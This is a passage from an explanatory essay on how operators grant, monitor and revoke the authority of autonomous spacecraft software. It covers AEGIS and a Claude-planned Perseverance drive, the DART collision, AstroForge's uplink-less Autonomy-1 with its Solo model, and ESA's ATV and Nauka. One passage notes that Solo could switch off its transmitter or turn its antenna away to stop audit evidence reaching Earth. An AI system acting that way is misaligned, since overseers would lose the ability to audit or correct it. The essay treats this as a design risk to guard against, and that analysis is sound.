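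The team used such evidence after an automatic drive ended on a slope with the camera facing west and the Sun in view. AEGIS found few targets in the badly lit picture and discarded them all because it could not estimate their distances reliably. For the following sols, operators solved the problem by pointing the camera away from the west, which changed the software's input without changing the program.

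Operators authorize AEGIS by including it in the rover's plan. They usually include it when there is a drive, but leave it out when energy is very limited or another activity needs the time. To revoke its authority, they only have to omit it from the next plan. Revocation may take a sol or more, which is acceptable because the limits on the laser work without help from Earth.

The teams also widened the software's authority in steps. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains that AEGIS on Curiosity at first only processed pictures and selected targets, and was later allowed to point ChemCam and fire the laser. These trials took several months. Perseverance started with a basic version of AEGIS in May 2022, and operators gained adjustable settings in February 2023.

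Operators sometimes rely on AEGIS more because they have less information themselves. In spring 2026, Curiosity's data did not arrive in time for planning and the team did not know exactly where the rover was, so they put two AEGIS observations into the plan (Schwenzer, 2026, *Mars Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852-4858*). This was sensible because AEGIS works from a picture of the rover's current surroundings and doesn't need the missing data.

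An AEGIS choice can also affect bigger decisions, such as whether to take a sample. In one case on Perseverance, measurements of the targets it chose showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, and the team drove on without using a sampling cycle. A scene profile that favours pale bedrock could make the measurements unrepresentative of a site, so scientists who use them this way need to account for how the software selected its targets.

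### Two drives planned by a model on Earth

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that JPL had planned using Claude, a generative AI model from Anthropic that can interpret images as well as text. The model ran on Earth and had no authority aboard the rover. It generated waypoints, the fixed points between which the rover drives, and engineers decided whether to send them to the rover.

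The model received orbital pictures and terrain slope data, according to NASA. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and drew a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL supplied knowledge from years of rover driving. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

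Engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The simulation tested whether the commands suited the flight software and predicted where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet. People also reviewed the plan. Ground-level images, which the model had not been given, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and in 2009 Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

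This change casts doubt on NASA's claims that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners and that it created the route without their input. The drivers altered the plan using a source of data the model lacked. A second reviewer with only the orbital pictures might have missed the same detail.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. Its onboard navigation software, AutoNav, could steer around obstacles between waypoints. The drives show that a model can draft a usable route under close supervision. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, says the engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. Two successful drives are too few to establish how often the model would propose a dangerous route.

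### When uncertainty shrinks the permitted area

Operators limit where AutoNav may drive by marking keep-in zones, where the rover may go, and keep-out zones, which it must avoid, on a map made from orbital pictures. The rover estimates its movement by comparing pictures as it drives, and small errors accumulate. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software shrinks the keep-in zones and enlarges the keep-out zones as uncertainty about the rover's position grows.

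On one drive of 655.8 metres over three sols, the uncertainty rose from zero to 32.92 metres. If each edge of a 100-metre corridor moved inwards by that amount, only about 34 metres would remain. A 60-metre corridor would close, and the drive would end.

The rover thus loses authority gradually as its data get worse, much as Eurasia Review recommends for permissions in general. Until 2026, mapping specialists on Earth had to restore that authority by comparing a panorama from the rover with the orbital map and sending back the rover's exact position, which could take a day or more.

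Mars Global Localization, which JPL announced in February 2026, lets the rover locate itself. After a sol's driving, the rover takes five pairs of pictures that cover the full horizon. The software turns them into a view from above and searches the orbital map for the place where brightness and height match best. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the algorithm takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within roughly 25 centimetres.

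A successful match resets the uncertainty to almost zero, and the keep-in zones return to nearly their full size. A wrong match is therefore more dangerous than no match, because the zones expand even though the rover's estimated position is wrong, and the rover could drive into a hazard. Bad navigation data had already contributed to the collision of NASA's DART spacecraft in 2005.

### What the team had to validate

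The team first tested the algorithm on pictures from 264 earlier stops and compared its answers with those of human experts. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.36 metres, with 99 per cent of the results within 0.93 metres of the human answer and no significant outliers. This is strong evidence, but even with no failures in 264 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. New terrain could also be harder to match.

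Another risk was the computer that runs the algorithm, a commercial phone processor that the rover originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. It is more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers but has no special protection against radiation. A simulation of severe conditions in a high Earth orbit predicted about 4,300 corrupted bits a day.

The helicopter processor checks its files for damage, calculates the position, reboots to clear its memory and calculates the position again. The main computer accepts the new position only if both results are identical, the calculation started from the right estimate, the correction is within a set maximum, and two measures of confidence are high enough.

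Repeating the calculation catches random damage, but if two patches of ground look alike, both runs could produce the same wrong match. The maximum correction and the confidence thresholds offer some protection against this error.

The team began by showing that it could run new software safely on the helicopter processor. It then processed old Mars pictures on board and sent the results to Earth without using them to update the rover's position. In the next stage, called shadow mode, the software processed live data but the rover did not act on the results. In the first shadow test, in December 2024, a picture failed its integrity check during transfer. In January 2025, the two calculations differed by one millimetre, and the system rejected them.

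A millimetre makes no difference to a rover's route, and the result would have passed under a more lenient rule. The strict rule led engineers to a hardware fault. Further tests revealed about 25 damaged bits in the processor's one gigabyte of memory, and the team found a way to isolate them while the algorithm ran.

The rover first used the new position in regular operations on 2 February 2026, in an area with few distinctive features, and again on 16 February. JPL overstates the change when it says that operators can now command drives of potentially unlimited length, because the rover still needs maps that people have uploaded and zones that they have judged safe. Operators can withdraw this authority by leaving the localisation out of the plan and determining the rover's position from Earth again.

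## DART and Autonomy-1: spacecraft that cannot receive commands

Unlike Perseverance's team, the operators of NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) could not withdraw their software's authority, because the spacecraft could not receive commands. In April 2005 it ran into the satellite it was supposed to approach. It is unrelated to the DART probe that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022. AstroForge, a Californian asteroid-mining company, now plans a mission called Autonomy-1, in which operators will also send nothing to the spacecraft after it separates from its launcher.

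### A day's flight without an uplink

DART had 24 hours to catch up with MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, approach to within five metres, circle it and move to a lower orbit. It had no uplink, so it could not receive commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the project considered this philosophically consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. DART flew only a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, so distance did not force the choice. The spacecraft carried a transmitter, and stations in Alaska, Antarctica, Svalbard and California were to collect its telemetry.

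A program called the mission manager took the place of ground controllers. NASA's press kit for the flight, *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology* (2005), describes it as able to skip events, change their order and re-plan the mission, and says engineers had run it through thousands of scenarios. The accident investigators, however, found that it was mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands that could not adapt to unexpected inputs. The contractor, Orbital Sciences, had carried this sequence over from its Pegasus rocket.

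### How the position estimate went wrong

DART's navigation software kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed and compared it with sensor measurements. If the two differed by more than a set limit, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. But that receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so every new estimate began with an error that led to the next reset. The cycle repeated about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

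An uncorrected error of 0.6 metres per second shifts the estimated position by 108 metres in three minutes. The software was supposed to adjust the estimate towards the measured position, and a setting called the gain determined how strongly it did so. Engineers had lowered the gain late in development, which gave the measurements too little weight for the estimated and measured positions to converge after the first reset. When the investigators analysed pre-flight test data with the original gain, the repeated resets stopped.

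The velocity error was a known bug, but the team never installed the fix. Most of the team believed that the navigation software did not use this reading, because the change to the reset logic that made the software use it was not adequately documented. The people testing the receiver therefore saw no need to correct the error. The simulator assumed a perfect velocity measurement, so thousands of simulated scenarios could not expose the fault. The team also did not properly test the lower gain, because the launch date was too close.

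A simple check on the data would not have helped. The navigation software was required to tolerate velocity errors of up to two metres per second, but it failed with an error less than half that size, so a check based on the design limit would have accepted the reading.

### From wasted fuel to a collision

The false estimates made DART fire its thrusters repeatedly to correct its course. Controllers noticed irregularities in the navigation before the spacecraft began its final approach from about 40 kilometres behind the target. As the approach started, roughly eight hours into the flight, they saw that DART was using far more nitrogen gas, its manoeuvring fuel, than expected. They realised the mission would probably end early but could do nothing about it.

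Near the target, DART was meant to switch from GPS to a laser sensor. At longer range the sensor gave only MUBLCOM's direction, but within about 200 metres it could also measure distance. The software would make the full switch only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres and kept steering towards MUBLCOM with increasingly accurate direction data but no reliable measure of distance.

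The collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before impact. If DART was already moving at its final speed of 1.5 metres per second, it was then about 125 metres from the satellite. But collision avoidance relied on the same navigation data as the guidance software. At the moment of impact, those data put DART 130 metres from the satellite and moving away at 0.3 metres per second.

MUBLCOM survived and resumed work after an automatic reset. The collision changed its orbit by 5.5 to 9.5 kilometres, according to FlightGlobal. DART left the area three minutes and 49 seconds after the impact, when its software calculated that fuel had reached the lower limit and began the preset departure. This kill condition worked as designed, but the fuel estimate was also wrong, and about 30 per cent of the fuel remained. If the software had overestimated consumption slightly more, DART would have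 left before the collision.

### Which check could have broken the chain

Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told reporters that the accident would not have happened if any one of its several causes had been absent, according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006). Several onboard checks could therefore have prevented it.

A limit on resets would probably have been the simplest safeguard. At one reset every three minutes, DART would have reset about 160 times in its first eight hours. A monitor that cancelled the approach after ten resets in an hour could have stopped the spacecraft tens of kilometres from MUBLCOM, even if nobody understood the cause. It would need only a counter and a clock, so position errors would not affect it.

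A second opportunity came at the missed waypoint. According to the press kit, DART would wait 300 metres from the target until its laser sensor had begun tracking, then move closer. A rule forbidding DART to approach without a measured distance would have enforced this plan. The rule would also have needed a timer, because DART used the faulty navigation data to estimate when it had reached 300 metres.

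For stronger protection, the investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. This would add equipment and cost, but it could catch navigation faults that nobody had predicted. DART's engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it kept working with reduced accuracy. Europe's cargo ship for the International Space Station applied the same principle by having a separate computer for aborting an approach.

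An uplink might also have saved the mission. Nearly three hours passed between the start of the final approach and the collision. DART orbited the Earth about every 100 minutes and there were ground stations near both poles, so controllers would probably have had time to order it to retreat. But they expected it to run out of fuel, not to hit the satellite, and might have let it continue in order to test the sensor. In the last 83 seconds, only an onboard check could have acted reliably.

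### Reconstructing the accident

Nobody knew at the time that DART had collided with its target. Controllers who relied on DART's own position estimate would have seen a safe gap between the two spacecraft at impact. To audit such a flight, an operator needs the software's conclusions, the raw sensor readings and an outside source, such as tracking of the target's orbit.

Both spacecraft remained in orbit, so the investigators had no wreckage to examine. They used telemetry, hardware tests and numerous simulations to work out separate sequences of events for the early retirement and the collision. The retirement plan helped preserve evidence by leaving DART in an orbit high enough to provide several opportunities to send stored telemetry. Although controllers had no uplink to stop the software, investigators could still conduct a detailed audit.

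Outsiders can check only part of that audit. NASA published a ten-page summary but withheld the full report because it contained export-controlled information.

### Autonomy-1 and the Solo model

AstroForge announced Autonomy-1 in September 2026. It plans to put a model called Solo in charge of the spacecraft, which will carry an instrument from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to measure the solar wind. According to N+'s *Compañía de Minería Espacial Lanzará su Primera Misión Autónoma en 2027*, a Mexican news report that quotes the company's statement, Solo monitors the spacecraft's condition, detects abnormal behaviour, chooses a response and coordinates the systems needed to carry it out.

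Solo runs on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output. Matt Gialich, the company's co-founder and chief executive, writes in *Flight Software at AstroForge* that this lower layer's jobs are to keep temperature and power within limits, cope with hardware failures and give operators clear information.

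If a battery charged more slowly than usual, for example, Solo might compare several days of readings, infer that the solar panels were badly aligned and request a turn towards the Sun. The flight software would then convert the request into hardware commands. In its description, the company does not say whether the flight software can reject a request. If it can, the limits it enforces set the boundaries of Solo's authority. Otherwise, the software's predictability offers little protection, because it will also carry out Solo's bad decisions.

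Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that Gialich calls Autonomy-1 the first mission that will complete all its work after separation without a command from the ground. The claim depends on the word "complete", because DART also flew without commands but met none of its 14 requirements for operations near the target.

N+ reports that the new spacecraft will be unable to receive instructions. In the statement N+ quotes, AstroForge says only that communication will be one-way, with the spacecraft sending telemetry and scientific data. The spacecraft may have no command receiver, or it may have one that the company does not intend to use. If it has one, AstroForge could still decide to send commands in an emergency. SatNow's *AstroForge Advances DeepSpace Bus for Commercial Deep Space Payload Missions* reports that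 the company's standard spacecraft, the DeepSpace Bus, accepts software updates by radio. If Autonomy-1 uses that design, leaving out the receiver would be a deliberate change.

### What the loss of Odin says about the uplink

AstroForge has good reason to want to rely less on ground stations. In February 2025 it launched Odin, a spacecraft that cost $3.5 million according to The Space Review, and never established reliable contact with it.

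According to AstroForge, Odin's automatic start-up sequence left the transmitter's power amplifier off, so the ground would receive no telemetry unless a command to turn the amplifier on got through. On the first pass, over Australia, the ground antenna was set up for radio waves of the wrong orientation (polarisation). The company's own signal may also have interfered with its commands.

Gialich's *Earning the Learnings* describes the next two days mostly as a series of ground-station problems. A mobile-phone tower caused interference at the station in India. On one pass there, the team got the wrong dish. On another, a test signal that nobody could remove drowned out any transmission from Odin for eight hours. A station in Kentucky needed another amplifier to detect weak signals. The best early evidence that Odin was operating came from radio amateurs, who picked up a 13-second signal about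 seven hours after launch.

Odin would have avoided its silent start if it had transmitted without waiting for a command, but AstroForge can make that change and keep the receiver. Most of the other faults affected reception on the ground, which a one-way mission needs just as much. If Odin was tumbling, as the company suspected, better onboard software might have recovered it, but that software could also run on a spacecraft with a receiver.

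The cost of antennas is a better argument, though it also has limits. AstroForge's *Ground Communications* lists large antennas with powerful amplifiers for transmitting to deep space, and large antennas with very sensitive amplifiers for receiving. Without an uplink, the company doesn't need the transmitting equipment or the staff who prepare commands, but it still needs the receiving equipment to collect telemetry. It may also lose a way to measure the spacecraft's distance, because ranging normally relies on the spacecraft returning a signal sent from the ground.

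AstroForge could make most of these savings by keeping the receiver but not booking transmission time. Removing the receiver saves only a little more, in parts and testing, and makes it impossible to send commands later. It also protects the spacecraft from anyone trying to take control of it by radio, and proves that nobody intervened. If AstroForge kept the receiver, it would retain emergency control, and ground station logs could provide much of the same proof.

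Signal delay does not justify leaving out the uplink either. AstroForge (2026) rates its spacecraft radio for distances of up to 20 million kilometres, which a signal covers in 67 seconds. The delay would be shorter for Autonomy-1, which Wall reports will stay in Earth orbit.

### Audit without revocation

One-way telemetry can support a good audit if engineers decide before launch what the spacecraft will send. For each decision, the spacecraft could report the sensor readings that Solo used, the responses it considered, the one it chose and what the hardware did next. Unlike the Remote Agent team, which could query its stalled software, Autonomy-1's engineers would have only the data that arrived.

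They also could not ask for a lost packet to be resent. The spacecraft would have to store important records and repeat them on several passes, which takes up transmission time that the science data also need.

If Solo can switch off the transmitter to save power, or turn the spacecraft so that its antenna points away from Earth, it can stop the evidence needed to audit it from reaching Earth. Engineers could prevent this by having the deterministic layer send a basic report at fixed times, whatever Solo decides. They would also need an automatic way to end transmissions, because operators are legally required to be able to stop a satellite's signals.

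Without an uplink, ground controllers can't revoke Solo's authority, even if telemetry clearly shows a problem. The usual command-loss timer wouldn't help, because no commands will arrive to reset it. The remaining options are a fixed expiry date and onboard monitors. For example, the deterministic software could take over after a set number of days, when the battery falls below a limit, or when Solo restarts too often. DART's accident is a reason for these monitors to use sensors that Solo's calculations cannot affect.

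False alarms also do more harm, because nobody on the ground can restore Solo's authority if a monitor wrongly removes it. Engineers could set a higher threshold, which would slow the response to real faults, or let the software regain control after a check. The higher threshold may be acceptable for a cheap spacecraft far from anything else. In Earth orbit, other operators share the risk, and they cannot ask Autonomy-1 to move out of the way.

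### What the shadow trial can show

AstroForge plans to try Solo first in shadow mode on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, which had not flown when the company announced Autonomy-1. In June 2026 Aerospace America reported that AstroForge had finished assembling the 200-kilogram spacecraft and would launch it that year with a lunar lander. N+ now gives early 2027 for both missions.

This schedule could leave very little time to learn from the trial. DeepSpace-2 needs three to nine months to reach its asteroid, so Autonomy-1 may launch before Solo has processed any data from the most demanding part of that flight. Autonomy-1 has no uplink, so engineers cannot use anything they learn after its launch to correct Solo on that spacecraft.

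Engineers can use shadow mode to check whether Solo runs reliably on the flight computer, responds in time, handles noisy or missing readings and raises false alarms. They can also compare its choices with those of the existing software and of people. On Perseverance, shadow tests of the rover's new localisation program uncovered damaged memory before the rover relied on the program's results.

But shadow mode cannot show the cumulative effect of Solo's decisions, because the spacecraft does not carry them out. Suppose Solo recommends running an instrument for longer each day, which would use an extra 2 per cent of the battery. In shadow mode, the spacecraft ignores the recommendation and starts every day with the battery at 80 per cent, so after 20 days the log would contain 20 decisions that each looked acceptable. If Solo were in control, the starting level would fall by 2 percentage points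 a day, and after 20 days it would be down to 40 per cent.

Such a trial of DART's navigation software would probably have shown the resets, because they came from an error in a real receiver and a badly chosen gain. It would not have shown the wasted fuel, the missed waypoint or the collision, which happened only when the thrusters acted on the false estimates.

A simulator can include those consequences, but only as accurately as it models the spacecraft, and DART's simulator left out the crucial error. The two methods complement each other, but neither replaces a flight in which the software has limited control.

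| Test | Sensor readings | Effects of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Modelled | Modelled |
| Shadow mode | Real | None |
| Limited control in flight | Real | Real, within set limits |

Another limit of shadow mode is that a trouble-free flight would test Solo for false alarms but reveal little about how it responds to faults. Even if ten unrelated faults occurred and Solo chose well every time, its true rate of bad choices could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can inject simulated faults to get more cases, as the Remote Agent team did, but these will mostly be kinds they have already thought of.

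The Curiosity team dealt with this gap by widening AEGIS's authority in steps. AstroForge could similarly give Solo control of a few reversible actions on DeepSpace-2, such as switching a heater or rescheduling a measurement, while the ground can still overrule it. If the company goes straight from the shadow trial to Autonomy-1, nobody on Earth will be able to reverse Solo's first decision with real consequences.

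## Europe's cargo ship and the Nauka module: stopping a vehicle at a crewed station

Five of ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicles (ATVs), uncrewed cargo ships of about 20 tonnes, docked themselves to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2014. Unlike DART, they could be stopped by a second onboard computer, by controllers in Toulouse or by the astronauts on the station. The Russian module Nauka, which has about the same mass, docked itself to the station in July 2021. Three hours later it began firing its thrusters, and for more than an hour nobody on Earth or in orbit could send it a command.

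### A second computer with its own thrusters

The ATV's main computer consisted of three identical machines that ran the same software and checked one another, according to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006). This computer flew the ship along predefined plans and handled most faults itself. But ESA required the ship to remain safe for the crew even after two failures, so the ship also carried a separate computer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit.

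During the approach, the unit compared the ship's position and the main computer's performance with data engineers had stored in advance. If the main computer failed, or if its manoeuvres endangered the station, the unit cut it off and commanded a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. It then turned the ship towards the Sun so the solar panels would supply enough power, and kept it in a survival mode. The limits that triggered these actions were kill conditions for the main software. ESA's description gives no figures for them, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far the ship could stray before the unit acted.

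The textbook *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* defines the manoeuvre as a fixed boost that takes a vehicle safely away from its target under all approach conditions. A fixed boost suits a monitor because the monitor doesn't have to diagnose the fault or plan a new route while the ship is metres from the station.

The unit had its own software, batteries, thrusters and sensors for tracking the ship's path. It shared only propellant with the main system, but that was still a possible weak point. DART's false position estimates made it waste fuel, and a similar fault on the ATV could have used up the propellant needed to escape if the unit had not intervened early enough.

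The unit contained two identical computers, a "master" and a "slave" that monitored the master and could take over from it. The second computer protected the ship against a broken part but not against a programming error, which both computers would have shared. ESA's main defence against such an error was to keep the program small and test it unusually thoroughly.

### Who could stop the approach

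The astronauts could see the ship's telemetry once it came within 40 to 50 kilometres and a radio link opened between it and the station. From then on they could order the avoidance manoeuvre themselves. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands for interrupting an approach:

- HOLD stopped the ship at its current position.
- RETREAT sent it back to the previous holding point.
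- ESCAPE sent it away from the station.
- ABORT had the same effect as ESCAPE but used independent software and hardware, in case the main computers had failed completely.

With four commands, the crew could match the response to the problem. A RETREAT caused some delay, while an ESCAPE or ABORT could postpone the docking by days.

| Distance from the station | The crew's part | Who normally decided what to do about a fault |
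|---|---|---|
| 40–50 km to 250 m | Watched telemetry | Toulouse |
| 250 m to 20 m | Also checked the ship on video | Toulouse, after a report from the crew |
| Under 20 m | Could send the ship away at once | The crew, if the ship left its corridor or its safety system had a problem |

The onboard unit could override the main computer throughout the approach. The flight director in Toulouse had far more data than the astronauts and could stop the ship even if they saw nothing wrong. There was time to use those data while the ship was more than 20 metres away. Closer in, the crew had to recognise a deviation and respond within a few seconds, according to an astronaut's account of the training on an ESA site.

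Either the crew or the controllers in Toulouse could stop the ship alone, but both had to approve the last few metres of the approach. The astronauts gave their authorisation, and then the controllers commanded the ship to continue. The imbalance was sensible because an unnecessary stop would cause a delay, while an unjustified approach could damage the station with people inside.

The crew could also judge the ATV's position partly independently of the ship's navigation. They had no window facing the ATV, so they used a video camera and an alignment device on the ship's nose. The numbers shown with the video came from the ship's own telemetry and could have been wrong. A similar camera on DART's target would have shown the approach that DART's own data missed.

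Controllers in Toulouse could reach the ship through either NASA's relay satellites or Europe's Artemis satellite, and ESA's *Flight operations* describes both routes as available at all times. The controllers therefore didn't have to wait for a ground station to come into range, which is usually the longest part of the delay in revoking a low-orbiting satellite's authority.

The crew's own command route failed once. In 2012 a cosmonaut sent the command to undock the third ATV, but the command apparently never reached the docking mechanism. CBS News' *European cargo ship undocking aborted* attributes the failure to a control panel in Zvezda, the Russian module to which the ship was attached. The fault only delayed a departure, but the same kind of failure during the last 20 metres of an approach would have mattered much more. This is a good reason to have both the onboard unit and a separate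 command route from Toulouse.

### Testing the way out before going in

ESA tested the escape systems of the first ship, Jules Verne, before letting it near the station. On 13 March 2008, controllers in Toulouse sent a command to start a preliminary test of the avoidance manoeuvre. The test succeeded, so ESA could go ahead with a full demonstration the next day, according to its *Jules Verne ready to demonstrate critical manoeuvre*.

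Spaceflight Now reported that, for the full test, the ship shut down its normal control system and relied on the Monitoring and Safing Unit, with no other computer to take over if the unit failed. About 60 controllers watched. ESA later acknowledged that a problem in survival mode would have made the spacecraft very difficult to recover. The manoeuvre worked. The unit could take authority from the main computer by itself, but in this test the control centre returned it, first to a fail-safe computer and then to the normal one.

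Two "demonstration days" followed. On 29 March the ship used satellite navigation to fly from 39 kilometres behind the station to 3.5 kilometres away, according to ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates key capabilities* (2008). It compared its GPS position with the station's to measure the distance between them more precisely. Controllers in Toulouse then sent the ESCAPE command, and the ship withdrew.

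ESA had a dedicated team assess the results, and ESA (2008) reports that NASA and the Russian partners also analysed the data before the second day went ahead. The decision to come closer was therefore shared with people outside the teams that had built and flown the ship.

On 31 March the ship came within 11 metres of the docking port, using an optical navigation system for the final part of the approach. Controllers confirmed that they could make it hold, retreat and resume, according to SatNews (2008). The astronauts then took an active part for the first time, using the RETREAT command to send it back to 19 metres and the ESCAPE command to send it away from the station. It was due to dock on 3 April.

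Each demonstration day tested a new navigation method and a way to move away from the station. If satellite navigation had gone wrong on the first day, the ship would still have been kilometres from the station. Before the partners had to trust the optical system at 11 metres, they had seen both the ordinary escape manoeuvre and the independent one work in space.

The tests were weaker evidence that the ship would detect danger. A healthy ship that obeys ESCAPE shows that the command path and thrusters work, but not that the onboard unit would notice a subtle navigation fault in time. ESA had to rely mainly on its ground tests for that, which covered every condition its engineers thought the software might face.

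### How Nauka turned the station

Nauka had trouble with its propulsion system soon after its launch on 21 July 2021. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a programming mistake wasted fuel and left controllers with only one attempt at docking with the station. Two days before the docking, NASA asked its flight dynamics team at Goddard Space Flight Center for contingency support as a precaution.

The docking itself went smoothly. The table combines times from SpaceNews and NASA with later accounts of how long the firing lasted.

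| US Eastern time, 29 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 a.m. | Nauka docks automatically with Zvezda |
| 12:34 p.m. | Nauka's thrusters start firing |
| 12:42 p.m. | The station loses control of its attitude |
| About 12:50–1:05 p.m. | Nauka's thrusters stop |
| 1:29 p.m. | The station regains control |
| About 2 p.m. | Nauka comes within range of a Russian ground station |

NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) gives the start of the firing as 12:45 instead, which may be when controllers noticed it. But Zebulon Scoville, the flight director in Houston, who had just taken over the console, remembered his warning board lighting up at 12:34. In an interview with The New York Times, reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said he first wondered whether the warning was false, then saw the thrusters firing on the video.

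Nauka was pulling the rear of the station down, so the front pitched up. The station made about one and a half turns and stopped upside down. Controllers then turned it another 180 degrees to restore its normal orientation. The fastest rotation was 0.56 degrees per second, or almost 11 minutes for a full turn, so slow that the seven astronauts barely felt it.

The slow spin could still damage equipment. Ground controllers stowed and locked the solar arrays, and the astronauts secured the radiators. The antennas no longer pointed correctly, and contact with the ground dropped out twice, once for four minutes and once for seven. Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency, which gave him access to more antennas in the United States.

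NASA first reported that the station had rotated 45 degrees, then corrected the figure to about 540 on 3 August. The lower number was the station's tilt when controllers discussed the problem with the crew, while Nauka was still firing. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021) also reproduces a warning from Scoville that the attitude plots were slightly deceptive. Past 90 degrees of pitch, two of the three angles that describe the station's orientation could no longer be told apart. To find the total rotation, an auditor needs the measured turning rates over time as well as the plotted angles.

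The next day, Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, issued a statement from Vladimir Solovyov of Energia, the company that built Nauka. He said that a brief software failure had caused the module to carry out a command to fire its engines and withdraw. The Moscow Times (2021) reported a fuller explanation from Sergei Krikalev, a veteran cosmonaut, who said that the control system had operated as if Nauka had not yet docked.

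A vehicle should withdraw if its approach goes wrong, and ESA had spent weeks proving that the ATV could do so. Once Nauka had docked, however, trying to withdraw was dangerous. Its authority to back away should have ended when its latches closed, preferably through a contact in the docking mechanism that blocked the thrusters regardless of what the software calculated. Solovyov's statement does not identify the reading that misled the software, so it is unclear whether the module had such a safeguard and it failed.

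### Pushing back without being able to switch off

Zvezda detected the tilt and began firing its thrusters against Nauka's, according to NASA's live commentary, which Zafar (2021) reproduces in *Astronauts Receive Small Scare As Space Station Accidentally Loses Orientation*. When Zvezda's thrusters seemed too weak, controllers also used the thrusters of a docked Progress cargo ship.

The turning effect of a thruster depends on its force and on its distance from the line through the station's centre of mass. A thruster 20 metres away has twice the turning effect of an equally strong one 10 metres away. Scoville described the contest as a "force fight" in which Nauka's longer lever arm put the station at a disadvantage. The Progress, docked on the opposite side of the Russian segment, provided more force and better leverage.

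These thrusters could cancel some of Nauka's push, but they had no effect on its software. To revoke its authority, controllers had to send the module a command to close its valves or disable its engines. They could normally send it through the station or directly from the ground, but Nauka had only just docked, and engineers had not yet set up the connection through the station. The module would accept direct commands only from ground stations in Russia, and its next pass over them was about 70 minutes away.

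By that time the firing had long stopped. Scoville said the thrusters petered out after about 15 minutes. The company Odyssey, which had two engineers on duty in mission control that day, says it took about 20 minutes. Scoville didn't know why they stopped. The New York Times article mentions reports that the propellant had run out, and Smithsonian Magazine states this as fact.

On the day of the firing, SpaceNews reported that Russian controllers had turned the thrusters off. This is hard to reconcile with the timetable, because the station had regained control about half an hour before the Russian pass. SpaceNews may have confused the end of the firing with a later command. In the live commentary, NASA's spokesman said disabling the thrusters would have to wait for the pass. Controllers then reconfigured the module so that its thrusters could not fire again, according to Zafar.

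If the propellant did run out, Nauka could no longer fire its thrusters after about 1 p.m., but it was still authorized to fire them for another hour. The earlier waste of fuel may have helped by leaving less to burn. An operator can't count on such luck, because with fuller tanks Nauka could have kept firing until the Russian pass.

Counter-thrust is also a poor substitute for a command because it uses propellant and puts loads on a structure that Krikalev called rather delicate. Odyssey notes that, to avoid damage, the station has to be in particular configurations when thrusters fire. The computers that command the thrusters can also fail, as they did in June 2007, according to *ISS Contingency Attitude Control Recovery Method for Loss of Automatic Thruster Control*.

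If Nauka passed over a Russian ground station in the three hours after docking, Russian controllers could easily have reduced the risk by disabling its thrusters until the space station could command the module directly. Solovyov mentioned a reliable internal command link in his statement the next day, so the gap in coverage was short, but the fault happened to occur during it.

### What a monitor must not share

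A monitor can fail together with the system it watches if both depend on something that breaks. DART's collision avoidance and guidance both failed because they shared navigation data that were wrong. Two copies of one program can also share a bug. On Nauka, people saw the fault within minutes but could not send the module commands, because they could reach it only through a Russian ground station that was out of range.

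Even a small overlap between the failures of a ship's main system and those of its monitor makes it much more likely that both will fail together. Suppose the main system fails dangerously on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor also fails on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail together on about one approach in a million. But if one in ten of the main system's failures also disables the monitor, for example by corrupting a sensor they share, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher, though each system is as reliable as before. Making the monitor's own hardware ten times more reliable would barely change the result.

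This is why ESA separated the ATV's sensors, power and thrusters as well as its software. Such separation can't be perfect. The same organisation set the requirements for both of the ATV's computers, so a wrong assumption about the station could have been built into both. ESA reduced this risk by hiring the Danish firm Rovsing, which had not written the unit's software, to test that software separately.

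### The price of independence

Duplicating batteries, sensors, computers and thrusters adds mass to a ship whose purpose is to carry cargo. The unit's software was also expensive to develop. It had only 15,000 lines of code, out of about one million on the whole ship, but about a dozen specialists worked on it from 2001 until March 2006. If the team stayed the same size, that is roughly 60 person-years, or 250 lines per person per year, not counting Rovsing's work.

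ESA placed the program in its strictest software category, which it had never used before and reserves for programs that are the last resort for saving a crew. Engineers analysed every line for numerical errors, tested the program on a computer like the one in the ship, and ran separate tests only to try to break it. The program worked in fixed steps of 100 milliseconds, and all its parts used the same data within each step. This made its behaviour repeatable and made timing bugs like the one that had stopped Remote Agent much less likely.

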